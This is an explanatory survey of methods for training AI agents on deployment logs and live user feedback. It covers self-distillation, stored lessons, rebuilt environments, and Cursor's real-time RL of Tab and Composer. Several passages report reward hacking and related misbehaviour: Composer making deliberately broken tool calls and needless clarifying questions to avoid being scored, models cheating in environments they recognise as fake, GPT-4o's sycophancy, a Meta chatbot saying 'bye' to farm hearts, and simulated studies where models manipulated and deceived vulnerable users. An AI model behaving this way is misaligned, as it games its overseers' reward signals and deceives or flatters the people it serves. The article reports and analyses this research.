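It also helps that completions are short. A finished line of code is everything the model should have written, whereas the analyst's finished spreadsheet doesn't show the order in which she worked. The team expects that agents that take many steps would need a verified sequence of actions or file changes as the target. In projects that last weeks, it would be hard to tell which of the agent's proposals contributed to the final version. The final version may also be a quick workaround that the programmer meant to replace.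 Echo's designers present the method as suitable for any agent whose users take responsibility for the outcome, but they have tested it only on code completion.

### Learning from the next message

A chat assistant receives the user's next message, which may be a complaint, a request for changes or a new topic, but it usually has no record of what the user finally did with its answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the next message to work out which parts of the answer were at fault.

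Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the assistant's reply and *o* the user's follow-up. The program gives the same model the original conversation again, this time with *o* included as a "future user message". It does not ask for a new reply. It calculates how probable each token of the old reply would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say, and compares this with the probability without that knowledge:

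A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) ÷ π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, y_i is the *i*-th token of the reply, and y_<i is everything in the reply before it. Training makes the token more likely in that context if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that seeing the complaint raises the model's probability for "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9. The log-ratio is log(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about +0.25, so training slightly reinforces the answer. Suppose the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.03. Its log-ratio is log(0.03 ÷ 0.6), or about −3.0, so training strongly discourages it. Once the model stops adding the comma, it also stops adding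 the unwanted explanation. The next user who asks for a one-word answer is then more likely to get one without having to complain.

This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It requires no ratings and no second model, but the model must understand what the user objected to. If a model is told that its proof contains an error and still can't find it, it learns little from the comparison. Irrelevant messages do little harm, at least in the examples the researchers examined. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the log-ratios for the email were close to zero.

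The main experiment used conversations from WildChat. The researchers took 14,000 from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3 per cent of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. These yielded around 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. They then repeated the training with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
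|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With random conversations, the maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B's maths and coding score fell even with the selected conversations, from 9.0 to 7.8, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that weaker models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

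Another possible reason is that users can easily see when an answer is too long or in the wrong format, but often can't tell that a calculation is wrong. The paper shows that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases a hidden reward representing how well the reply suits the user, so a user who is happy with a wrong answer would push the model towards wrong answers.

The logged replies came from OpenAI's models, so this training was off-policy and the researchers had to approximate their method. They tested the on-policy version only with simulated users. When the simulated user preferred short, casual answers, a judge favoured the trained model over the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 exchanges. The model also reversed its style when the preference flipped after 250 exchanges. Such fast adaptation is risky because the method alone can't distinguish an honest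 correction from an attempt to coax the model into unsafe behaviour.

None of these tests required the model to carry out a job with tools over many steps. The results mostly concern style and instruction-following, and the effects on written maths and code were small and mixed.

### Writing lessons and training on them

An agent can learn some lessons only after many actions. It might try a dozen ways of submitting a form before it works out which fields the system checks. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model write such lessons down and then train it to act as if it had read them.

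In the first stage, the model reads logs of its own attempts one after another. Each log contains its actions and the text the environment returned. After each log, the model adds a lesson, such as a rule it has inferred, to a running list. Nobody tells it which lessons are correct.

The second stage moves the lessons into the model's parameters. The program takes a recorded attempt, cuts it off just before one of the model's turns, and has the model write a fresh reply from that point. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the same history together with the lessons. Training then reduces

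L(θ) = average of (1 ÷ |y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) )

where *x* is the recorded history, *y* the fresh reply, |y| its length in tokens and *e* the lessons. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. After training, the model should behave as though the lessons were in its prompt when they are not. The company can then redeploy it, collect new logs and repeat both stages.

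The fresh replies make the data on-policy, even though the company has no access to the customer's system. But the model writes only one reply from each recorded point, and the data doesn't include the effects that reply would have had.

The researchers tested this on two small text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid while avoiding two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6-by-6 grid. They removed the rules from the prompt so that the model had to discover them. In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 7.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent with lessons in its prompt, and to 21.4 per cent after training on them. When the researchers used the raw logs instead of the lessons, the trained model reached only 7.8 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning the logs into general statements.

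The model's own experience was also more useful than another model's. On Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 7.3 per cent. It reached 22.7 per cent with lessons from a 4-billion-parameter model and 31.1 per cent with lessons from its own attempts. The researchers suggest that the larger model's lessons may describe strategies the smaller one can't carry out. If the same holds for real work, a company's records of its own system would offer something it couldn't get from a competitor's logs, but one comparison on a nine-square board is weak evidence for that.

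Unlike most of the WildChat results, these are about carrying out tasks. Dong and colleagues at Microsoft describe the method as needing no reward, but after every move the games display text showing whether the move was legal and whether the player hit a wall, fell into a hole or reached the goal. That text is a very reliable outcome signal. Office software may show that an invoice was sent, but it won't show that the invoice went to the wrong client. The rules of these games also stayed the same in every attempt, while two customers may want the same form filled in differently.

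### Keeping the lessons outside the model

A company can skip the training stage and instead give the agent a searchable store of lessons. The agent's parameters stay frozen, but the system as a whole still improves. This is one form of continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment and retaining the skills gained.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this approach in *Learning on the Job* with Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. After each conversation, the agent writes at most one rule of the form "when this situation arises, do this". In later conversations, it can search the saved rules and is instructed to reread any relevant ones before taking an important action.

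The test consisted of 97 banking tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to find the right procedure in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Each agent attempted every task four times, and the lessons from earlier attempts stayed in the store.

Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without memory. When it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, the figure rose to 10.3 per cent. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the figure reached 17.0 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with the same corrections. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 when told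 only whether it had succeeded.

One concern is that the agent was tested on tasks whose answers it had already been shown. Tablan and colleagues reply that the stored rules describe situations, that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the rules also helped another model. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent with Claude's stored rules, and Claude improved from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent with Mistral's. But both sets of rules came from attempts at the same 97 tasks, so these results show that one model can use another's rules but not whether the rules help with new tasks.

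The first attempts better indicate whether lessons carry over between tasks. The agent tried every task once before retrying any, so it reached the later tasks with lessons from many others already in its store. Yet Mistral Large solved only 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt with corrections and 5 with verdicts, compared with 6 without memory. By the fourth attempt it solved 23 with corrections and 14 with verdicts. Lessons from one task barely seem to have helped with another. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule, and they acknowledge that they did not test unfamiliar kinds of task.

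That may still be good enough for a help desk that gets the same requests every week. But each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct and arrived as soon as the conversation ended. A real company would need a source of correct actions, such as an expert review or the notes on a resolved complaint.

### Rebuilding the task

A log can be useful even if nothing in it is worth copying. It records what a user wanted done and part of the setting, and a developer may be able to reconstruct both as a training environment. A model can then attempt the task from scratch as many times as the developer wants.

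Wu and colleagues at Alibaba did this on a large scale with public logs of command-line agents:

1. Software replays the file operations in the log and restores each file to the earliest state that the log shows. It leaves out files that the agent created, so the new environment doesn't contain the solution.
2. An AI agent adds files and settings that the task needs but the log never displayed. In the logs of command-line work, this raised the average number of files from 2.9 to 22.4.
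3. A model inspects the result and rejects it if important material is still missing.
4. Another model condenses the user's messages into one self-contained request.

This method produced 37,273 usable environments from about 360,000 logs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Replay alone gave enough context for 40 per cent of the command-line tasks, and adding the missing files raised this to 94 per cent. The added files are partly invented, since no procedure can recover the contents of a private file that the agent never opened. In a manual check of 30 rebuilt environments, 8 contained substantial material that the task didn't need, though none revealed the solution.

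The researchers then had a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the recovered tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on its solutions. The smaller model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0 to 52.1 per cent. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on an equal number of the original logs had lowered the score to 36.7. The difference of more than 15 points reflects both the rebuilt environments and the fact that the new solutions came from a much better model. The quality of the environments did matter, because in one test setup solutions produced after replay alone gave a score of 48.7, compared with 52.9 when the missing files had been added.

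Once an environment exists, a developer can set new tasks in it. The score in that setup rose from 46.2 to 58.1 when training used new tasks and only solutions that passed automatic tests. The same recipe scored 52.8 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. A rival method that started from the same model reported 49.4; it grows tasks from a set of verified examples and doesn't use logs in this way. The logs may therefore have given some advantage over purely synthetic tasks, though other differences between the two projects could explain the gap.

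These logs came from public research collections, and the model was trained to imitate a teacher. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks outside programming. They started from 1,570 recordings of people successfully completing tasks in phone apps, such as ordering food, and built working copies of 50 apps.

Each recording shows only one path through an app. One may begin on a home screen set to Xi'an and another on one set to Beijing, and the software has to identify these as the same page with different settings. It first combines all recordings of an app into a single description of how the app behaves. Where recordings conflict and nothing in them explains why, it leaves that behaviour out. A program then builds a copy of the app from the description, replays every recording in the copy and repairs any mismatch.

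The replay catches errors that ordinary tests miss. In the Meituan app, tapping the option to disable quick payment opens a confirmation, and the setting changes only after the user confirms. A copy of the app built by another method turned the setting off immediately. The copy still passed a test of the final setting, so a model practising in it would have earned its reward without learning to confirm.

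To measure the effect of checking app copies against the recordings, the researchers trained one model in copies checked this way and another in copies checked only against the builder's own understanding of the app. In simulation, the two models improved by similar amounts, 16.7 and 17.7 percentage points. On real phones, the first model improved by 15.7 points and the second by only 9.7. After further training with tasks chosen to suit the learner, the final model outperformed the original by 16.3 points on 100 real-phone tasks.

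The recordings thus improved practice in a simulation, even though the model never imitated them. This complicates Reed's contrast between simulation and deployment, since records of real use can make simulations more faithful. But the people in these recordings had agreed to demonstrate the apps, and no AI system took part. A developer could commission more such recordings without having any customers.

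Copying an insurer's internal claims system would be harder than copying a food-delivery app. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the missing software. The model uses a rulebook compiled from old logs and tracks changes, so an agent that deletes a file and later tries to open it gets an error. This made the simulated responses more accurate than simpler prompting did across nine environments, but the researchers did not test whether training agents in these simulations improves them.

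Many tasks also need someone to play the user. In *SWE-Together*, Wu and colleagues rebuilt tasks from coding sessions to evaluate agents, and a language model plays the user. It checks the agent's progress after every turn and usually stays silent, but it may clarify a request, redirect the agent or add a requirement from the original session. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) reports experiments to validate such simulated users on 89 tasks taken from recorded sessions. Simulated users would also need to be realistic in a training environment, or the agent would learn to satisfy users who behave differently from real ones.

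At least one developer, Xiaomi, already uses requests from ordinary work in reinforcement learning. It collects real development requests from its own employees as one source of tasks for coding agents, according to the technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

### What each method needs from the record

| Method | Needed from the record | Where the better behaviour comes from | What the tests measured |
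|---|---|---|---|
| Echo (Dong and colleagues) | Starting code and the user's final version | The user | Accepted code suggestions |
| Self-distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Conversation, reply and next message | The same model after it has seen the message | Preferred answers, instruction-following, written maths and code, knowledge |
| Online Experiential Learning (Dong and colleagues) | Actions and the environment's responses | Lessons the model wrote | Games won |
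| Learning on the Job (Tablan and colleagues) | Conversation and a verdict, ideally with the correct actions | Stored rules | Banking tasks completed |
| Terminal-Universe (Wu and colleagues) | Request and enough file contents to rebuild the setting | A stronger model | Command-line tasks completed |
| Trace2World (Wang and colleagues) | Screens and actions from successful work | Practice in the rebuilt app | Phone tasks completed |

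The user's next message is the easiest of these to obtain, since any chat log with a second turn contains one, but it often includes no feedback. The user's final version is available inside a code editor but seldom in a chat log. The rebuilding method suits coding agents' logs well because agents read and write files through recorded tool calls. The age of a log also matters less with this method, because the task can still be worth practising even though an old model's steps soon become poor examples.

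The source of the better behaviour matters most to the leading developers, because a company with the strongest model has no better teacher to copy. It therefore can't repeat the Terminal-Universe experiment unchanged. It would have to let its model practise in the rebuilt tasks and reinforce the successful attempts, which requires a reliable way to score them. Self-distillation needs no teacher, but it mainly trains the model to do unprompted what it can already do once someone points out the problem. Users can add something new by supplying a missing fact or an unwritten company rule, provided the model understands it.

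Reed's argument is about carrying out work, so the WildChat results are the least relevant to it. The games and the banking tasks involve sequences of actions, but they provide more reliable feedback than most companies could. None of these experiments trained an agent on real customers' records of multi-step work and then measured whether it got better at that work. Echo had real users, but each suggestion was a single step. Trace2World measured multi-step work on real phones, but its training data came from people working without an AI system.

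## What happens when a live product is trained on its users' reactions?

Cursor has trained two models on the reactions of people using them for real work. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Composer is a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. The company deploys a version of each model, turns what users do next into a reward, and deploys an updated version within hours.

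### Learning when to suggest nothing

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

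0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

At *p* = 0.4, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At *p* = 0.1 it loses 0.15, so the model does better by making no suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training program has to work out how to adjust the model's parameters to raise the average reward. It relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

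∇J(θ) = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the suggestion (or the choice to show none), and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ makes that choice. R is the reward for that choice, J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters. Training makes an accepted suggestion more likely in similar code and a rejected one less likely.

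The formula holds only if the suggestions being averaged come from the version that Cursor is now updating, which is why on-policy data matters. After an update, the old logs contain reactions to suggestions the model may no longer make, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions to it. In September 2025, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

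The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions (Jain doesn't give the real rate), they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Programmers who find bad suggestions distracting would notice the difference, but these figures don't show that Tab got better at writing code. The team behind Tencent's CodeBuddy also reported that the assistant's share of users' code had risen, but Jain gives no such figure for Tab.

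RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method. The group had too few users, so a language model graded the suggestions instead. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model from the same family that was about 20 times its size but had not received this training. A language model seems to have supplied both the reward and the test score, so the result suggests that the training procedure works but provides no evidence about real users.

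### Composer's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users. Software in the editor records how they respond, and the company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. The training program then updates all the model's parameters. Before deploying the new checkpoint, Cursor tests it to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

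Developers go to this trouble because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They can copy a codebase and a command line almost exactly, but it is harder to copy a programmer who gives a vague instruction, changes her mind and gets annoyed when the agent edits the wrong file. Researchers are building simulated users, but Jackson and colleagues argue that these always introduce some error.

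The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. User reactions are a noisy reward, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make any progress. Old data could also push the model to correct problems it no longer has. For example, if users of an earlier version disliked its long explanations, training on its logs would keep pushing the model towards shorter ones even after the explanations had become short enough.

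Cursor reports three results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, and the company doesn't give error margins, starting levels, the number of users or the number of five-hour cycles behind the gains. The largest change is in speed. The other two measures probably resemble the signals that make up the reward, so a model that gamed those signals could also do well on both measures.

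### How much of the training is live?

Most of what Cursor has published about training Composer concerns simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. The model attempts these tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the product and a duplicate of the company's servers. The main text describes no training on live users' reactions.

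Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and the open model Cursor started from scored 36.0. The gains in the A/B tests of Composer 1.5 look modest by comparison, though those tests measured different things.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to write it again until the original tests pass. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that independent tests ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own tools. Cursor put 85 per cent of the computing budget into additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.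 That figure doesn't separate live training from simulated training, and Cursor's accounts don't give the split either.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains why Cursor still needs simulation. Live training is inefficient at present because expensive chips sit idle while the company waits for fresh reactions. It also can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad agent and so won't give it feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation before putting the model in front of users.

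Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, adds that a simulation lets the model try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the training program can compare them with the four that failed. A live request produces one attempt and one reaction, and a bad reaction might only mean that the task was hard. A failed attempt in a simulation also wastes only some computing time, whereas a failed live attempt spoils somebody's work.

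Live training can therefore improve an agent that people already find useful, but for the jobs whose execution records Reed says are missing, a developer may first have to train the agent some other way. Cursor could do this easily because GitHub is full of working codebases that it can turn into training environments, and Cassano says the company doesn't buy any environments from outside suppliers.

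### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. In the first, Composer began to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's software originally threw out any example with a broken tool call, so these attempts avoided the negative reward that a normal attempt would probably have earned. Training probably didn't have to reward the broken calls to produce this behavior. Penalizing normal attempts made them less likely, which would leave broken calls more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples and counting them as negative.

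The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question could not. Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some questions are welcome, since programmers often leave out details that an agent needs. But the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

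In both cases, Composer learned to avoid being scored. Tab's designers deliberately gave their model that option by setting the reward for showing nothing at zero. A programmer loses little when Tab shows nothing, because she can type the line herself. But if she asks Composer to fix a bug and it replies with a needless question, the bug is still not fixed.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward may contain a flaw. But it argues that cheating is also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain or leave if it isn't. Cursor can then treat each failed hack as a bug report.

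There is good evidence for part of this. Cassano says that models sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Some hacks exist only because the task is artificial. While Composer 2.5 was rebuilding deleted features in simulation, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. A user who had lost a function might welcome such a shortcut, which counts as cheating only because the developer had hidden the answer to test whether the model could write it.

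But Cursor found these two hacks without any users, by having AI agents monitor the training, so a simulation can reveal cheating if someone looks beyond the score. Cursor also discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring of editing rates, and the account doesn't say that users had reported them. Users probably supplied the evidence in a weaker sense, since real sessions made the drop in editing matter, but someone still had to be tracking the editing rate to notice it.

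Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model on the condition that the reward truly captures what users want. Users can't ensure that it does when they don't notice a problem. The vibe-coded sessions in SWE-chat suggest that this happens in coding, where a reward for edits that persist would count barely checked code as a success. In other products, users have noticed the problematic behaviour and liked it.

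### When users like the wrong thing

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after completing its release on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse. The company calls this an early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

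OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

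This episode provides evidence for and against Cursor's argument. Users in the small A/B test rewarded the model's fault, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. After the full release, two days of monitoring, including feedback from a larger and more varied group of users, revealed the problem that the test had missed, but by then those users had already been using the faulty model.

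Researchers at Meta measured the same kind of trade-off in a more controlled way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The team chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

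The researchers trained a small model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A moderate version gave the heart reward a weight of 0.1, and an aggressive version gave it 0.3. These two versions and a baseline without the heart reward each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

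| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The confidence intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even by the published calculation, the moderate version's gain is barely distinguishable from zero, which shows how much data a rare signal requires.

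The "bye" figures result from reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to have received one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These results don't suggest that the model had learned to carry out new tasks.

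Han and colleagues found that the predictor they used as a reward was good at forecasting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in users' hearts. But hearts are only loosely related to good answers. The predictor also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned down their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

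*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported worse outcomes in simulations. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the feedback of simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Such a change would barely show in an average across all users. The simulations were designed to look for the problem, however, and neither OpenAI nor Meta reports that a model had learned to single out vulnerable people.

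### Can users keep a model from degrading?

A model that learns from its own deployment learns partly from its own output, which can be harmful even when training uses no reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, and rarer kinds of content gradually disappeared. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that performance holds up if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. Neither study included users who could reject bad outputs.

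Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tests whether such rejection is enough. A small language model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night, the training program fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The model's score came from 50 other tasks that it never trained on. Only the judge changed between the main conditions, each of which ran for 14 days with up to five separate copies of the model:

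| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The copies that judged their own work improved quickly, averaging 55 after a week, but then lost most of the gain, even when they could read what the user had said. In a separate year-long test, five such copies peaked at about 52 and finished at 5, below where they had started.

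A copy that learned from true outcomes was still at 61 after a year. It also trained every night on its own attempts, so learning from its own output alone can't explain why the others declined. The main difference was that a reliable check had removed its failures, although the self-judging copies also got second attempts and an additional kind of training, which could have contributed.

Companies rarely know whether an agent completed a user's task, so Kongsilp built a separate model to interpret users' reactions. This model could mistake politeness for success. In one case, a simulated shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The model gave this reaction the highest score, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five copies of the agent in that experiment scored between 0 and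 3 after their first night of training and never recovered.

An improved interpreter first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five copies scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the result with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although almost all their lessons were still correct. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

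The results were worse when users could not check the work. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test related to the τ-bench banking tasks, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had made wrongly or not made at all. The interpreter classified their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models tested completed 23 per cent of the exam tasks at the start and 4 per cent after 30 days. Much office work is similar. For example, a manager may accept an analyst's spreadsheet without checking it.

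All the users in this study were simulated, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in WebShop scores came from learning a very simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in only 19 per cent of the exam tasks. Composer is hundreds of times larger, learns from bad reactions as well as good ones, and has to pass tests before each deployment, so a few misread reactions are unlikely to ruin it quickly.

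Cursor also uses whether an agent's edits persist as a signal. Politeness doesn't affect this signal, because a programmer who thanks the agent may still delete its code. Kongsilp recommends similar evidence for future systems, such as whether a shopper later returns an item. But this kind of evidence can't reveal a fault that the user never finds.

Even when every success label was correct, scores fell on some tasks. When the larger model learned only from τ²-bench conversations that had truly succeeded, about three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, because it was already better at those. Its score rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks. It fell from 11 to 6 per cent on retail tasks, even though the model practised them daily, and from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom tasks, which it never practised. The tests were small, and only the telecom drop is clearly larger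 than the noise. A company that trained only on its agent's successes could face the same problem, since most of those successes would come from the tasks the agent already did best.

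## When is this data cheaper than the alternatives?

Cursor and Tencent train their models on the activity of people who already use their products, so storing one more session costs them almost nothing. Dong and colleagues, who built Echo at Tencent, call this low-cost access to real-world experience, but say the raw logs are too noisy to train on efficiently. Most of the expense comes later, from searching the logs for the few useful sessions and turning them into training material.

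### From a log to a usable record

A rough formula for that expense is:

cost per usable record = processing cost per session ÷ (permitted share × usable yield)

The processing cost covers reading, filtering and cleaning a session. The permitted share is the fraction of sessions whose users allow training. Permission is a separate term in the formula, so usable yield here means only the fraction that passes filtering and checking.

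Suppose processing costs $0.05 a session and half of users give permission (both numbers are invented). For the yield, take 2.3 per cent, the share of SWE-chat sessions that Huang, Du and Lan kept for their test of personalised guidance. The cost is then 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.023), or about $4.35, and the company processes about 87 sessions for each one it can use. The result changes quickly when either share changes:

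| Permitted share | Usable yield | Cost per usable record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | $0.67 |
| 50% | 2.3% | $4.35 |
| 50% | 1% | $10.00 |
| 10% | 2.3% | $21.74 |
| 10% | 1% | $50.00 |

The formula overstates the cost of each usable record if a company can check users' permission settings before it processes anything. Refusals then reduce the number of records, but each usable one still costs $0.05 ÷ 0.023, or $2.17. Browser Use, whose software lets AI agents operate web browsers, does something similar. According to Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, requests under a restrictive data agreement never enter the collection.

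The formula underestimates the work that remains after filtering. Browser Use had several hundred million user requests and wanted to turn some of them into tasks for reinforcement learning. Merging similar requests left about ten million distinct tasks, from which the company took a sample. It then used a small language model to find tasks that needed a browser, were clear enough to grade and could be repeated without doing damage. About 13 per cent passed, at a cost of roughly $20 per 1,000 suitable tasks. The company kept about 93 per cent of those after dealing with personal data, partly because it could often replace real people's details with invented ones. Trial runs showed that a little over 40 per cent of the remaining tasks were both possible and hard enough. A fifth of the tasks that reached the last stage had defects, so about 4 in every 100 sampled tasks survived.

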